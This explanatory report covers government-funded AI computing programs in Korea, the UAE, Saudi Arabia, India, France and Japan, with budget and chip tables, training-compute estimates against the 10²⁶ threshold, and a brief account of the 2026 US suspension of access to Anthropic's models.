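# State-funded AI computing programs in Korea, the Gulf, India, France and Japan, and frontier AI safety rules

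## What the programs are and what frontier safety rules cover

Governments outside the United States and China are paying for large numbers of AI chips, and some want to train models that compete with the best. South Korea's government plans to begin building such a model in March 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). It has proposed 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of public investment and will choose who gets the money through a new competition (Jie, 2026, *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*).

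If the project succeeds, the winner will have a system that can probably find and exploit flaws in other people's software about as well as the leading American models. Most people would want it tested for that ability before release. It is not obvious what would require the winner to do this, or what would require it of the developers that the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, France and Japan support with public chips or money.

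### Terms

A sovereign compute program is a government-backed effort, with substantial public funding, to secure AI chips and data centres under some national control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that organisations define sovereign AI differently. It argues that in practice countries get "partial sovereignty", in which they control some layers, such as data or language models, and depend on foreign suppliers for others, such as chips.

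A state-backed developer is a company or institute that trains AI models with public chips, public grants or state equity. A frontier developer is one whose models are at or near the best in the world. Much of what follows is about whether any organisation is both.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying six by the number of parameters (learned numerical values) the model uses at any one time and by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in its training data. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an online index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists 33 billion parameters in use at a time and about 10 trillion training tokens for A.X K1, a December 2025 model that SK Telecom built under Korea's existing national model project. That gives 6 × (3.3 × 10¹⁰)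 × 10¹³, or roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Some laws use training compute as a proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model might be.

SK Telecom also released A.X K1 with open weights, meaning it published the trained parameters. Anyone can run or alter the model, and SK Telecom cannot take the release back.

A middle power is a state other than the United States and China with enough money, market or expertise to affect how AI is built or governed. Lists of middle powers differ. Chatham House, a London research institute, names sixteen states and the European Union, ranging from Singapore, third in one global ranking of AI capacity, to Vietnam, which is 58th. CNAS tracks every country except the United States and China, so it doesn't have to decide which ones qualify. France is a boundary case because it hosts Mistral, which promotes itself as a frontier AI company. If "middle power"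 is reserved for states without a frontier developer of their own, France's status depends on whether Mistral counts as one.

### Five ways a safety duty can reach a developer

The frontier safety regime is the loose collection of commitments, laws, tests and licence terms meant to keep the most capable models from causing severe harm. There are five ways a developer can become obliged to test a model.

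A developer can make a voluntary commitment, usually by publishing a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. A legislature can impose duties by law, often only on developers whose training compute passes a set threshold. A government that provides chips or money can require safety testing as a grant condition. The United States can attach terms to export licences for American chips. A safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can examine a system itself, preferably before the public can use it, in a pre-release evaluation.

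Only the first channel depends wholly on the developer's goodwill, though safety institutes often need the developer to cooperate too. The grant condition is the channel that state funding creates, because a government that pays for the chips gains leverage over the developer.

### How many programs there are

By mid-2026, CNAS had found 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023. *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), CNAS's commentary on version 2.0 of its index, dates 41 of them to the first half of 2026, more than in any other half-year except the previous one, which had 51. Infrastructure, such as data centres and schemes that give researchers and companies access to chips, made up 80 percent of the 41 new projects, up from 62 percent in the previous six months.

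What counts as a project matters for reading these totals. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), the methodology memo for the first version, sets three tests:

- The government must give material support. That takes both a document, such as a law, a contract or a memorandum of understanding, and a contribution, such as money, land, tax credits or computing time. Verbal endorsements do not count.
- The project must have the explicit aim of treating domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset, for security, for the economy, or for culture and language.
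- The public contribution must reach $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for models and data. Where a government does not publish the budget, CNAS researchers judge the scale from things like hardware and model size.

The chips must also be located in the country or its region, and the project must date from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, or later. Mere purchases of commercial AI services and regulations without investment do not qualify.

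CNAS deliberately set those floors low so that poorer countries would be included. As a result, its count includes projects of very different sizes. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, counts as one project, and so does a €25 million, 112-processor AMD extension to a French supercomputer in Montpellier.

The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of all disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds, according to CNAS. These totals combine announced plans with money that governments have already spent, so the shares may not reflect actual spending. India has the most projects of any country, eleven, but the number of projects is a poor measure of its computing power.

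There are also far fewer than 184 potential frontier developers. A data centre can be built without anyone using it to train models, and most of the model projects that disclose a starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model. Some countries train models from scratch, but CNAS judges that, as of August 2026, all of these "lag far behind the frontier". So the safety question is mostly about what a small number of developers might build with the chips now on order.

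Much of this "sovereign" capacity depends on American suppliers, according to the same data. Nvidia provides the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company. As CNAS points out, a government that builds its own data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies shifts its dependence to another layer of American technology.

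### Why governments build

Most of the governments' stated motives do not require a frontier model. Japan's are largely economic, and Chatham House cites productivity and a sharp decline in the working population. India's strategy stresses health care, agriculture and the country's many languages. Saudi Arabia hopes to attract at least $20 billion in investment, and HUMAIN, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, is investing in Arabic models.

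A system well behind the frontier can do much of this work. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model of modest ability, to translate confidential documents. According to CNAS, the adapted model outperforms Meta's Llama Scout on that task.

Security motives are more mixed. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel US-headquartered companies to hand over data they store abroad, and Chatham House finds that concern about this is growing even among US allies. A domestic data centre with a domestic operator partly addresses that concern, whatever model runs in it. Non-democratic governments also build because they want to control the content that AI systems produce for their citizens.

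Bargaining power is another aim of these programs. The United Arab Emirates has used its cheap electricity and public wealth to win OpenAI's first large data-centre project outside the United States. Korea's lead strategist has argued for control of the whole chain, so that no critical part depends on a foreign company or government. France is pursuing what CSET calls a "third way" between the American and Chinese systems, while still buying American chips.

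In February 2026 few observers expected these motives to lead to the frontier. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper published that month, recommended four strategies: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two AI superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using systems from several. None of them involves building a model to match the best. Yet by October Korea was planning one to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). In between, the United States had shown that it was able and willing to cut off foreign access to the best American models.

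### The access cut of June 2026

These models came from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude series. Around the start of June, it announced it was extending access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. On 9 June it released two new versions, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, including in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

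Three days later, on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government used export control law, which governs sales of sensitive technology abroad. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models.

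An administration official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, and that officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The order also fit awkwardly with the administration's own executive order from earlier that month, which had set up voluntary testing of advanced models before release and explicitly avoided a licensing regime. Anthropic complied but objected. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. It argued that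 one narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. That same week, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of approved customers. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to its other partners, including the international ones.

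Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the reported technique, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American safety institute, had tested it. Anthropic also promised to expand US agencies' early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

For a government in Seoul or Paris, the reasons for the cut probably mattered less than the way it ended. Lutnick wrote that his office had approved Fable 5 to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the resulting environment for AI companies as ad hoc. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) concluded that much of the world now depends on "the whims of the U.S. government" for access to frontier AI.

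Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, drew a similar lesson in July. Bae said in The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* that frontier models are "almost like nuclear weapons" and that governments would want more control over them. Bae expected that China, whose best models are open today, might close them too. The ministry was still trying to persuade the rest of the government to pay for a frontier model at that time, and by October it had a figure to announce.

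The surge in sovereign AI projects came before the cut, and Korea's national model project was under way by 2025. The cut therefore did not prompt governments to start building, though it may have changed some governments' ambitions. The CNAS data end in June 2026, so they cannot show the cut's effect.

The fear of losing access again also does not always justify building a frontier model. Winter-Levy and his co-authors argue that the right strategy depends on how fast frontier AI advances and how far the best systems are ahead of open or cheap alternatives. When that gap is small, a country that loses access to the best model can switch to an open one and lose little.

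Still, the fear of being cut off is the motive that bears most directly on safety. A modest model can be enough for a ministry that wants better public services in Korean or Hindi, but one that fears losing Mythos wants a model that can do what Mythos does. Bae used Mythos as the yardstick for what Korea would need. Much of Mythos's value comes from its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is also why Washington was worried about who could use it.

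Anthropic could withdraw its models within hours because customers reach them through servers that it or its partners control. Nobody can withdraw a model once copies of its weights have spread. Open weights therefore appeal to a government that fears being cut off, and tests before release are the last chance to keep a dangerous open-weight model out of circulation.

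## How public money becomes computing capacity

To expand AI computing power, Korea, India and Japan mostly buy or rent chips and allot them to developers. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia mainly put state money into companies that build data centres with foreign partners, while France mainly steers private investors towards building them. The choice of method matters for safety because it largely determines who controls the chips, and a developer needs thousands of them for months at a time to train a competitive model from scratch. A data centre in Abu Dhabi that runs ChatGPT adds capacity for an existing service without creating a new developer.

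### Korea's shared chips

The Korean government's 2025 budget included about 1.46 trillion won to buy some 13,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training). Three Korean cloud companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, agreed to install and run them. In March 2026 the government invited bids for another round, worth roughly 2 trillion won and open to foreign companies too, as 최 reported in *'블랙웰' 넘어 '베라루빈'까지... 정부, 2조원 규모 GPU 인프라 강화사업 공고* (2026). That round covered Nvidia's Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin.

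Developers compete for a share of the public chips. In August 2026 Korea's science ministry cut its national foundation model project from four teams to three: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. Each gets about 1,000 GPUs for the second half of the year. A ministry official quoted in 안's *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (2026) put the cost of renting that many chips for six months at about 40 billion won per team. That is roughly 9,000 won, or a little under $7, per chip per hour.

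The ministry plans to keep two of the three teams and originally promised each of them 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027. Nam says that promise stands and that the two finalists can choose to join the new frontier project or adapt their existing models for particular industries.

Some of Korea's public computing money pays for running AI models rather than training them. The 2027 budget proposal included 250 billion won for a free public chatbot service, which consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT will provide using Korean models. Officials expected this to cover renting about 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips, enough to serve ten million users a day.

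### The frontier project

By autumn 2026 the ministry had concluded that 1,000 chips would not get any team near the frontier. It asked companies and experts whether handing out more GPUs under the same competition would close the gap. Second vice science minister Ryu Je-myung said in an interview that they agreed the state had to concentrate its resources instead (안, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, 2026).

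The government responded with the 4.7 trillion won frontier project. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) itemises the September budget proposal, which set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 Vera Rubin-class chips and 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data. The chip budget, which officials usually round to 3.9 trillion won, comes to 385 million won (about $285,000) per chip, more than three times what the ministry budgeted per chip in 2025. The chips are newer, but the sum presumably also covers servers, networking and other equipment.

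The data purchase is modest by comparison. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on about ten times as many tokens, so the 800 billion won would buy only a supplement to a training set.

The state will provide the money as equity, whereas it funded the earlier project with grants. Ministers give two reasons. Ryu wants the public to share in any returns. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament on 23 October that the ministry had first planned to give the frontier project to the two winners of the existing competition. It then worried about being accused of favouritism, because each company would go from about 1,000 chips to more than 10,000. It therefore opened a separate contest and switched from grants to equity (서, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, 2026).

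Several basic questions were still open in October:

- **The owner of the chips.** One option is a special purpose company, a firm set up for this project alone. The company could then own the chips while the state owned shares in the company. Bae said the ministry had not decided.
- **The builder.** Ryu promised that startups and companies outside the current competition would get a fair chance. He was also considering some advantage for the two finalists.
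- **Foreign investors.** The ministry had not seriously examined whether to let them in.
- **The private share.** Ryu wanted private investment corresponding to the state's roughly 5 trillion won. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, described a 16 trillion won project with 11 trillion from private investors.

If private investors only match the state's contribution, the project will have about 10 trillion won, 6 trillion less than in Park's version. Park objected that a company of that size could give one group a monopoly, and that the government might pressure businesses to fund it. The state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the investment before it goes ahead.

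Even the larger sum would not put Korea level with the American companies. Ryu called competing with them as equals unrealistic and set the target close to the level of the top Chinese models. Even if Korea can pay for 10,000 chips, they may not be enough to reach that target.

### Parliament's vote

The South Korean government can now pay for its planned 4.7 trillion won investment in frontier AI, because the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026 by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. The government plans to invest the money through a new Future Fund, which was the most contested part of that budget, according to 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026).

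The fund draws on extra tax revenue from Korea's booming semiconductor industry, so Korean chip sales will in effect help pay for Nvidia's chips. The main opposition party wanted to use the windfall to repay government debt, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The two sides agreed to keep the fund but cut its planned spending from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won, 조 reported in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (2026).

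The frontier project seems to have avoided that cut. The ministry's final AI budget is 9.4 trillion won, as the government had proposed. Of this, 4.6 trillion won is for GPUs, data and talent to start work on a top-tier national model, according to 박 in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (2026). The drop from 4.7 to 4.6 trillion is probably rounding, since the chips and data in the September proposal add up to 4.65 trillion. But 박 gives only the total, so the figure of 10,000 chips still comes from the proposal.

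The ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and to choose the recipient around February 2027, as 이 reported in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (2026). So at the start of December 2026, the project had money but did not yet have a developer or chips.

Concentrating so much on one project leaves less public computing power for everyone else. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the government to publish its rules for allocating GPUs early and to reserve some for small companies and university laboratories. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) also quotes a company head who fears that officials seeking quick results will favour large organisations.

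Korea also directs more capital through its Public Growth Fund, which combines state and private money, than through the frontier project. The fund provided more than 8 trillion won in investment and other financing to AI-related companies through November 2026. It plans to provide more than 10 trillion won to AI-related sectors in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). That money is spread across many firms, most of which will never train a large model.

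### India rents, and Japan subsidises

India's government subsidizes computing time on privately owned chips. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, including about 45.6 billion for computing. Data-centre companies bid to offer GPUs by the hour. Startups, researchers and public bodies then apply for time, and the government covers up to 40 percent of the cost.

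By late 2025 the companies had committed about 38,000 GPUs, at an average subsidised price of around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. In February 2026 the government announced plans for 20,000 more. The Indian price is not comparable with the Korean estimate of nearly $7 because it is subsidised and averaged across many types of chip, including weaker ones.

The headline count is also a poor measure of what any one developer can do. The GPUs belong to more than a dozen companies and sit in different data centres, but training a large model requires thousands of chips with fast connections between them. The largest single allotment, to the Bengaluru startup Sarvam AI, is a better measure. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam to build a national language model and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. That was about four times as many chips as each Korean team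 gets now, though Sarvam's were older, and less than half as many as Korea plans for its frontier project.

Japan has subsidised both AI developers and the companies that rent chips to them. The economy ministry launched GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge) in February 2024. GENIAC pays part of selected developers' computing costs for a limited period. Early recipients included the University of Tokyo, the startup Sakana AI and a subsidiary of the AI company Preferred Networks. The developers rent the chips and keep their models.

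Separately, the ministry helps Japanese cloud companies buy hardware. In 2024 it promised up to 50.1 billion yen to Sakura Internet and up to 42.1 billion to SoftBank. These companies own the chips and can rent them to other customers. The state also owns some capacity through AIST, a public research institute that has run a machine with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips since January 2025.

Japan then moved, like Korea, from many small grants towards one large project. The economy ministry's budget for the fiscal year that began in April 2026 included 387.3 billion yen (about $2.5 billion) for domestic foundation models, data infrastructure and AI for robots and other machines. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government planned about 1 trillion yen of support over five years. Much of it would go to a new company involving SoftBank and Preferred Networks that would aim to build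 a model of about a trillion parameters.

The annual budget covers more than that model, and the five-year sum was planned spending that later budgets would have to fund. Neither figure is directly comparable to Korea's 4.7 trillion won, which is for one project in one year.

### State companies and foreign tenants in the Gulf

The Gulf states work at a different scale. Data-centre developers there usually announce a site's power capacity instead of its chip count, because power limits how many chips the site can run.

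The main AI company in the United Arab Emirates is G42, an Abu Dhabi group chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser. The state fund Mubadala is a shareholder. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster within it. G42 builds the cluster, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The partners planned to bring the first 200 megawatts online in 2026.

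Emirati money can pay for a data centre on Emirati land while an American laboratory decides what runs inside. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, but only a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42. The rest would go to American companies with data centres in the UAE.

In November 2025 the US government authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. Each allowance is more than three times the number of chips Korea plans to buy for its frontier project, though Korea's chips would be a newer generation.

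G42 can also use chips outside the UAE. In 2023 it began building a network of supercomputers called Condor Galaxy with the American chip company Cerebras, starting in California. G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, have used these machines to train models. The number of chips in the UAE is therefore a poor measure of what the country's developers can use, because it omits machines abroad and includes chips meant for foreign tenants, who account for much of the domestic capacity.

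HUMAIN, founded in May 2025, develops AI models and rents out computing capacity. It has announced far more capacity than its Arabic models would need. Its early agreements covered up to 500 megawatts of Nvidia systems over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips, and up to 500 megawatts of AMD systems.

In November 2025 HUMAIN and Elon Musk's company xAI announced a data centre of more than 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia. Amazon's cloud business also planned to deploy up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh with HUMAIN. Amazon could rent its capacity to Saudi developers or anyone else, while xAI, an existing American developer, would use the data centre itself. The figures in these agreements are maximums, often spread over several years, rather than counts of working chips.

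The state-owned Gulf companies could later gain more control by declining to renew their tenants' leases. They would keep the buildings, the power supply and, if they bought them, the chips. Until then, leasing gives a Gulf government revenue and bargaining power, but no model of its own.

### France's private campuses and public machines

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment, nearly all of it from private or foreign investors rather than the French government's budget. The UAE pledged €30 billion to €50 billion, and the Canadian investment company Brookfield pledged €20 billion. The investors can delay or cancel their plans. France offered sites, faster grid connections and nuclear electricity.

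The largest project is a campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris, with a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. The partners are MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Mubadala and G42 founded; Bpifrance, the French state investment bank; Mistral; and Nvidia. As of May 2025, they planned to start construction in the second half of 2026 and begin operations in 2028.

The Fouju campus combines the French and Gulf approaches. A foreign state's money pays for much of the site, and the French state takes a stake through Bpifrance. Mistral, a French developer, is a partner, but the partnership does not reserve the whole campus for it, so Mistral's share of the capacity will matter more than the total.

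Mistral is adding computing capacity elsewhere without waiting for Fouju. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, with about 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips and 44 megawatts of power. It planned to start running the site by the middle of the year. It has announced a €1.2 billion project in Sweden, which it expects to open in 2027. Mistral controls this capacity itself, but public money is still involved through Bpifrance, which is a Mistral shareholder and was one of the seven banks that made the $830 million loan.

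Public supercomputers are a smaller source of computing capacity, and access to them is mainly for research. Jean Zay, a French national machine near Paris, gained 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips in an extension that opened in 2025. Researchers can use it free if they publish their results. France is also building a much larger machine, Alice Recoque, with the European Union's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC. The EU and participating states share the cost of EuroHPC machines, and startups can apply for time on some of them. Developers share public supercomputers with scientists from many fields, so these machines suit experiments and mid-sized models better than a long training run at the frontier.

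In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for four "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. In April it raised the number of gigafactories to as many as five. Public money would cover only part of the cost, and private consortia would build and run the sites.

### Domestic chips and leased chips

Power per chip allows a rough comparison of projects that differ greatly in size. Mistral's site near Paris has about 3 kilowatts of power for each chip. At that ratio, Korea's 10,000 frontier chips would need roughly 30 megawatts, or somewhat more because newer chips draw more power. The first stage of Stargate UAE could hold about 60,000 chips, and the full gigawatt about 300,000.

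Measured by power, then, Korea's frontier project would be about 3 percent of the size of Stargate UAE. Yet the Korean project is more likely to produce a new developer, because the government is buying the chips for a Korean company to train a model. OpenAI already has models, safety policies and access to much larger data centres at home. Moving some of its work to Abu Dhabi raises questions about security and control, but does not increase the number of organisations that can build a frontier system.

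Three groups of chips therefore deserve the closest attention: the pool that Korea's winner will receive, the chips that G42 and HUMAIN keep for themselves, and Mistral's own clusters. Japan's new model project would belong on this list if it receives all of its planned support. India's pool is large, but most users get only a small share of it.

The table lists the two Gulf states separately and gives the date of each figure. Amounts and capacities are planned unless the status column lists them as in use.

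| Program | Money | Chips or power | Owner | Main users | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 4.6–4.7 trillion won for the frontier project (2027 budget, December 2026) | About 13,000 GPUs (2025 budget); 10,000 Vera Rubin chips (September 2026 proposal) | Cloud companies host the state-funded pool; frontier owner undecided (October 2026) | LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage; later the frontier winner | Three teams have about 1,000 GPUs each (August 2026); frontier selection due around February 2027 |
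| UAE | $3.54 billion for the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud alone (CNAS, mid-2026) | 1 GW for Stargate UAE, within a 5 GW campus (May 2025) | G42 builds Stargate UAE | OpenAI at Stargate UAE; G42 and Emirati institutes elsewhere | First 200 MW due in 2026 (May 2025 plan) |
| Saudi Arabia | Public Investment Fund capital; no single program budget | Up to 500 MW each of Nvidia and AMD systems (May 2025); more than 500 MW for xAI (November 2025) | HUMAIN and its partners | HUMAIN, xAI, Amazon's cloud customers | Multi-year agreements (2025) |
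| India | 103.7 billion rupees over five years (March 2024) | About 38,000 GPUs (late 2025); 20,000 more planned (February 2026) | Private data-centre companies | Startups, researchers and public bodies; 4,096 GPUs for Sarvam AI (April 2025) | Shared pool in use (late 2025) |
| Japan | 387.3 billion yen for models, data and physical AI (fiscal 2026) | 6,128 H200 chips at AIST (January 2025); no chip count for the new model | Cloud companies; AIST | GENIAC developers and researchers; later the new model company | AIST machine in use (January 2025); five-year model plan reported in December 2025 |
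| France | €109 billion of mostly private pledges (February 2025) | 1.4 GW at Fouju (May 2025); 13,800 GB300 chips at Mistral's site (March 2026) | Fouju partners; Mistral; public research bodies | Mistral and researchers; Fouju's other users undecided (May 2025) | Jean Zay extension in use (2025); Mistral site due mid-2026; Fouju due in 2028 |

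## Whether the programs produce frontier models

By December 2026 no state-backed developer in Korea, the Gulf, India, France or Japan had released a frontier model. The developers that publish enough detail to check have used at most about a twentieth of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model in two American state laws. The chips now on order could perform that many operations within weeks. However, building a frontier model takes more than compute, and models below the frontier can also be dangerous.

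### Training compute so far

As a rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. The factor is six because, for each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per active parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

The number of parameters in use can be much smaller than a model's total size, because most large models are now mixtures of experts. These contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. LG AI Research built one such model, K-EXAONE, for Korea's national model project. K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion at a time. LG trained it on 11 trillion tokens, which gives:

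6 × (2.3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.52 × 10²⁴ operations

LG's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) also gives 1.52 × 10²⁴, so the company probably used the same formula. The figure covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to favor the approaches that score well.

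SK Telecom released A.X K2, its second model for the project, in July 2026. It has 688 billion total parameters, compared with 519 billion for A.X K1, but SK Telecom's *A.X K2* model card lists the same 33 billion active parameters. A.X K2 took less compute to train than A.X K1 because SK Telecom used fewer tokens, about 8.5 trillion according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
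|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute, UAE | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.8% |
| LLM-jp-3 172B (2024) | National Institute of Informatics, Japan | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.2% |
| K2-V2 (2025) | MBZUAI, UAE | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.0% |
| K-EXAONE (2025) | LG AI Research, Korea | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5% |
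| A.X K1 (2025) | SK Telecom, Korea | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.0% |
| Sarvam 105B (2026) | Sarvam AI, India | about 10 billion | 12 trillion | 0.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.7% |
| A.X K2 (2026) | SK Telecom, Korea | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7% |

Mistral does not publish the size of its training sets, but the formula still gives the number of tokens a model would need to reach a given threshold. Mistral Large 3, its flagship of December 2025, uses 41 billion parameters per token, so it would have needed more than 40 trillion training tokens to pass even 10²⁵ operations. K-EXAONE 2.0, which LG released in July 2026, uses 37 billion and would have needed 450 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶, about forty times as many as its predecessor was trained on.

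Both LG and the startup Upstage also reused earlier models. LG enlarged K-EXAONE to make the second version. Upstage transferred part of its first model's weights into Solar Open 2, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). A full count should include the earlier model's compute, but adding another 10²⁴ or so would not bring either company near 10²⁶.

Announcements usually give total parameters, which can make a project sound closer to the frontier than it is. Money Today (2026) reported that SK Telecom wants to build trillion-parameter models. The new company that Japan's government plans to support has the same goal. Training a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations if the model used 40 billion parameters per token, which is less than Falcon 180B took in 2023.

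### What the new clusters could train

The length of a training run is the total number of operations divided by the useful operations that all the chips together perform per second. According to Nvidia's specifications, a Rubin chip performs about 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in FP8, the 8-bit number format that LG and SK Telecom both use for training. In BF16, a more precise 16-bit format, the same chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁵.

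Those are peak speeds, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Meta reached 38 to 43 percent of peak when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in BF16, and FP8 runs usually reach a smaller share of their peak. At an assumed 30 percent, Korea's planned 10,000 chips would perform about 5.25 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second in FP8 and reach 10²⁶ operations in 22 days. The same run would take 96 days in BF16.

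The next table applies the same assumptions to the other clusters. The times are minimums because they assume that each cluster works as a single machine on a single training run.

| Cluster | Days to 10²⁵ operations | Days to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| One current Korean team: 1,000 GPUs, if they are B200s | 86 | 860 |
| Sarvam's allotment: 4,096 H100s | 48 | 480 |
| Japan's AIST machine: 6,128 H200s | 32 | 320 |
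| Mistral's site near Paris: 13,800 GB300s | 6 | 56 |
| G42 or HUMAIN: 35,000 GB300s each, if they buy the full allowance | 2 | 22 |
| Korea's frontier project: 10,000 Rubin chips | 2 | 22 |

On chips alone, G42, HUMAIN, Mistral and Korea's winner could each pass 10²⁶ training operations within two months. The older and smaller clusters would take too long to be practical.

But developers have not used the full capacity of the chips they already have for training. SK Telecom used about 1,000 GPUs for A.X K1, according to Asia Business Daily's *SKT Elite Team's AI Model Surpasses DeepSeek... 519 Billion Parameters*. If those were B200s, the whole run would have taken only about 17 days at the assumed speed. Sarvam's chips could in theory have performed almost 4 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, about fifty times the estimate for training Sarvam 105B. Developers also need chips to prepare data,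 test ideas on small models, repeat failed runs and do reinforcement learning.

Data is another limit. A model with 300 billion active parameters would need about 56 trillion tokens for its training to reach 10²⁶ operations. That is more than five times the training set of A.X K1, and the Korean budget proposal would fund about one trillion more tokens. A developer can repeat data or generate synthetic text, but doing either well takes skill, and generating text also takes compute.

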